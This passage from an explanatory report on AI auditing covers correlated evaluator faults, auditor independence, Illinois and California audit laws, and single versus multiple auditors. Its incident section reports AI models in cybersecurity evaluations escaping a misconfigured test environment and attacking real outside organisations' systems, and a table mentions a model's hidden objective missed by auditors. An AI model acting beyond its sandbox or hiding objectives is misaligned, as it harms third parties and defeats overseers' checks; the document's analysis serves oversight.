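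| Tools | Two verifiers certified ten false claims because of one library | Choose a second verifier that computes its bounds with different software |
| Access | An audit team that could only chat with a model missed its hidden objective | Give at least one team the weights and training data |
| Specification | Two proof checkers followed one specification | Compare the specification with how the system behaves |

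A team counting second checks should count two evaluators as one if a single fault would probably mislead both. In the eight-claim example, if A and B use the same faulty library, claims 1 to 4 have only one check against that fault.

Auditors who share findings too early can also make their checks less independent. Suppose two auditors each have an independent 70% chance of finding a fault, so both miss it 9% of the time. If the second gives up half the time after hearing that the first found nothing, both miss it 19.5% of the time. To avoid this, each auditor can submit written findings before seeing the other's. They should still compare notes afterwards, since partial results from one may help the other establish something new.

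Funding can have a similar effect. Two auditors who depend on the same developer for their next contract may both play down an awkward finding. Hiring a second auditor on the same terms doesn't help, but having someone other than the developer choose or pay one of them could.

It isn't always possible or useful to remove everything the evaluators share. Two evaluators who work from entirely different specifications may check different claims, and then neither provides a second check on the other.

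### One contractor, several developers

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers had incidents in cybersecurity tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta said on August 5 that a configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation. The model then exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service.

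Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during evaluations conducted with Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulated environment cut off from the internet, but a configuration problem had left a connection open. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed another incident related to Irregular, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website and the model attacked the real one. (OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face's systems in a separate incident, by exploiting an unknown vulnerability.)

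According to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), Irregular said that Meta's incident involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. One contractor's mistake had therefore affected two competing developers. A third developer using the same environment would not have provided an independent check on it.

The error was in how the tests were contained, so the incidents aren't evidence that Irregular's tests missed faults in the models. Sharing a supplier can also help, because a contractor that finds a problem with one client's tests can warn the others. Meta learned of its breach from Irregular. But a developer that wants a second check on its test environment needs someone who didn't build it.

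### What current rules require

Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

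The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires such a developer to "retain a third party" each year for an audit. One auditor using one method is enough. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. A developer could pass while relying on a single kind of safety test.

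Illinois's frontier AI law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) lists this among the law's main obligations. The requirement could lead developers to use several evaluators, but the text sets no minimum number.

The law regulates funding and access more closely. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor may still hope to be hired again. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits could make it harder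 to compare two auditors' findings and estimate what both missed.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 regulates auditors. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a registry by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or seek a job with a company while auditing it. None of the duties in the summary concerns the number of auditors or the variety of their methods. The governor signed a second bill the same day, SB 813, which Ramos describes as a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

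Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily committed to embedding outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment for his company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could get much better access, and they would add to coverage if they ran tests that the companies' own staff don't. But they could lose some independence if they adopted the staff's tools and assumptions.

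Requiring two auditors for every developer might not achieve much at first. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the technology industry group TechNet objected before the bill passed that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Daniel Didech, a sponsor, replied that enough small specialist firms and large accounting firms can do the work. If only a few of them turn out to be competent, requiring two auditors would send every developer to the same few firms, which may share methods and suppliers.

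### The case for a single strong auditor

Hiring one team costs less than hiring several because each team has to learn how the system works. Suppose a budget pays for 100 days of work and each team needs 20 days to prepare. One team has 80 days left for testing, two have 60 between them, and four have 20. A second team is worth hiring only if its different methods make up for the lost testing time.

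Fewer auditors also mean fewer chances for secrets to leak. If each auditor with access to a model's weights has an independent 1% chance of letting them be stolen, the risk with five auditors is 4.9%. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the added risk may outweigh the value of what the fifth auditor would find.

The third advantage is clear responsibility. When several firms share an audit, each may assume that another will catch a problem. Two auditors who each relax and find only 50% of faults together miss 25%, even if their errors are independent, which is worse than the 20% missed by one diligent auditor who finds 80%. The Illinois law requires the lead auditor to sign the results, so at least one person is accountable.

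A single firm can provide some diversity by using different methods, and for many systems this may be the best use of a small budget. But its staff share an employer and a client, and they may also use the same tools and interpret the specification the same way. The firm therefore can't give an independent second opinion on its own judgment.

Several evaluators can also work under one responsible organisation. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, proposes that each evaluator check only for the kinds of failure it is competent to detect. The final report would record where evaluators disagreed instead of averaging their findings, and a named institution would be responsible for the decision.

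In the eight-claim example, A could be the lead auditor and sign the report. C and D would examine only claims 6 to 8, which A can't certify, and would get access only to the parts of the system they need. B would check claims 1 to 4 only where a false certificate would do serious harm. The team would certify all eight claims without paying for a full second audit, but claims 7 and 8 would still depend on one evaluator each.
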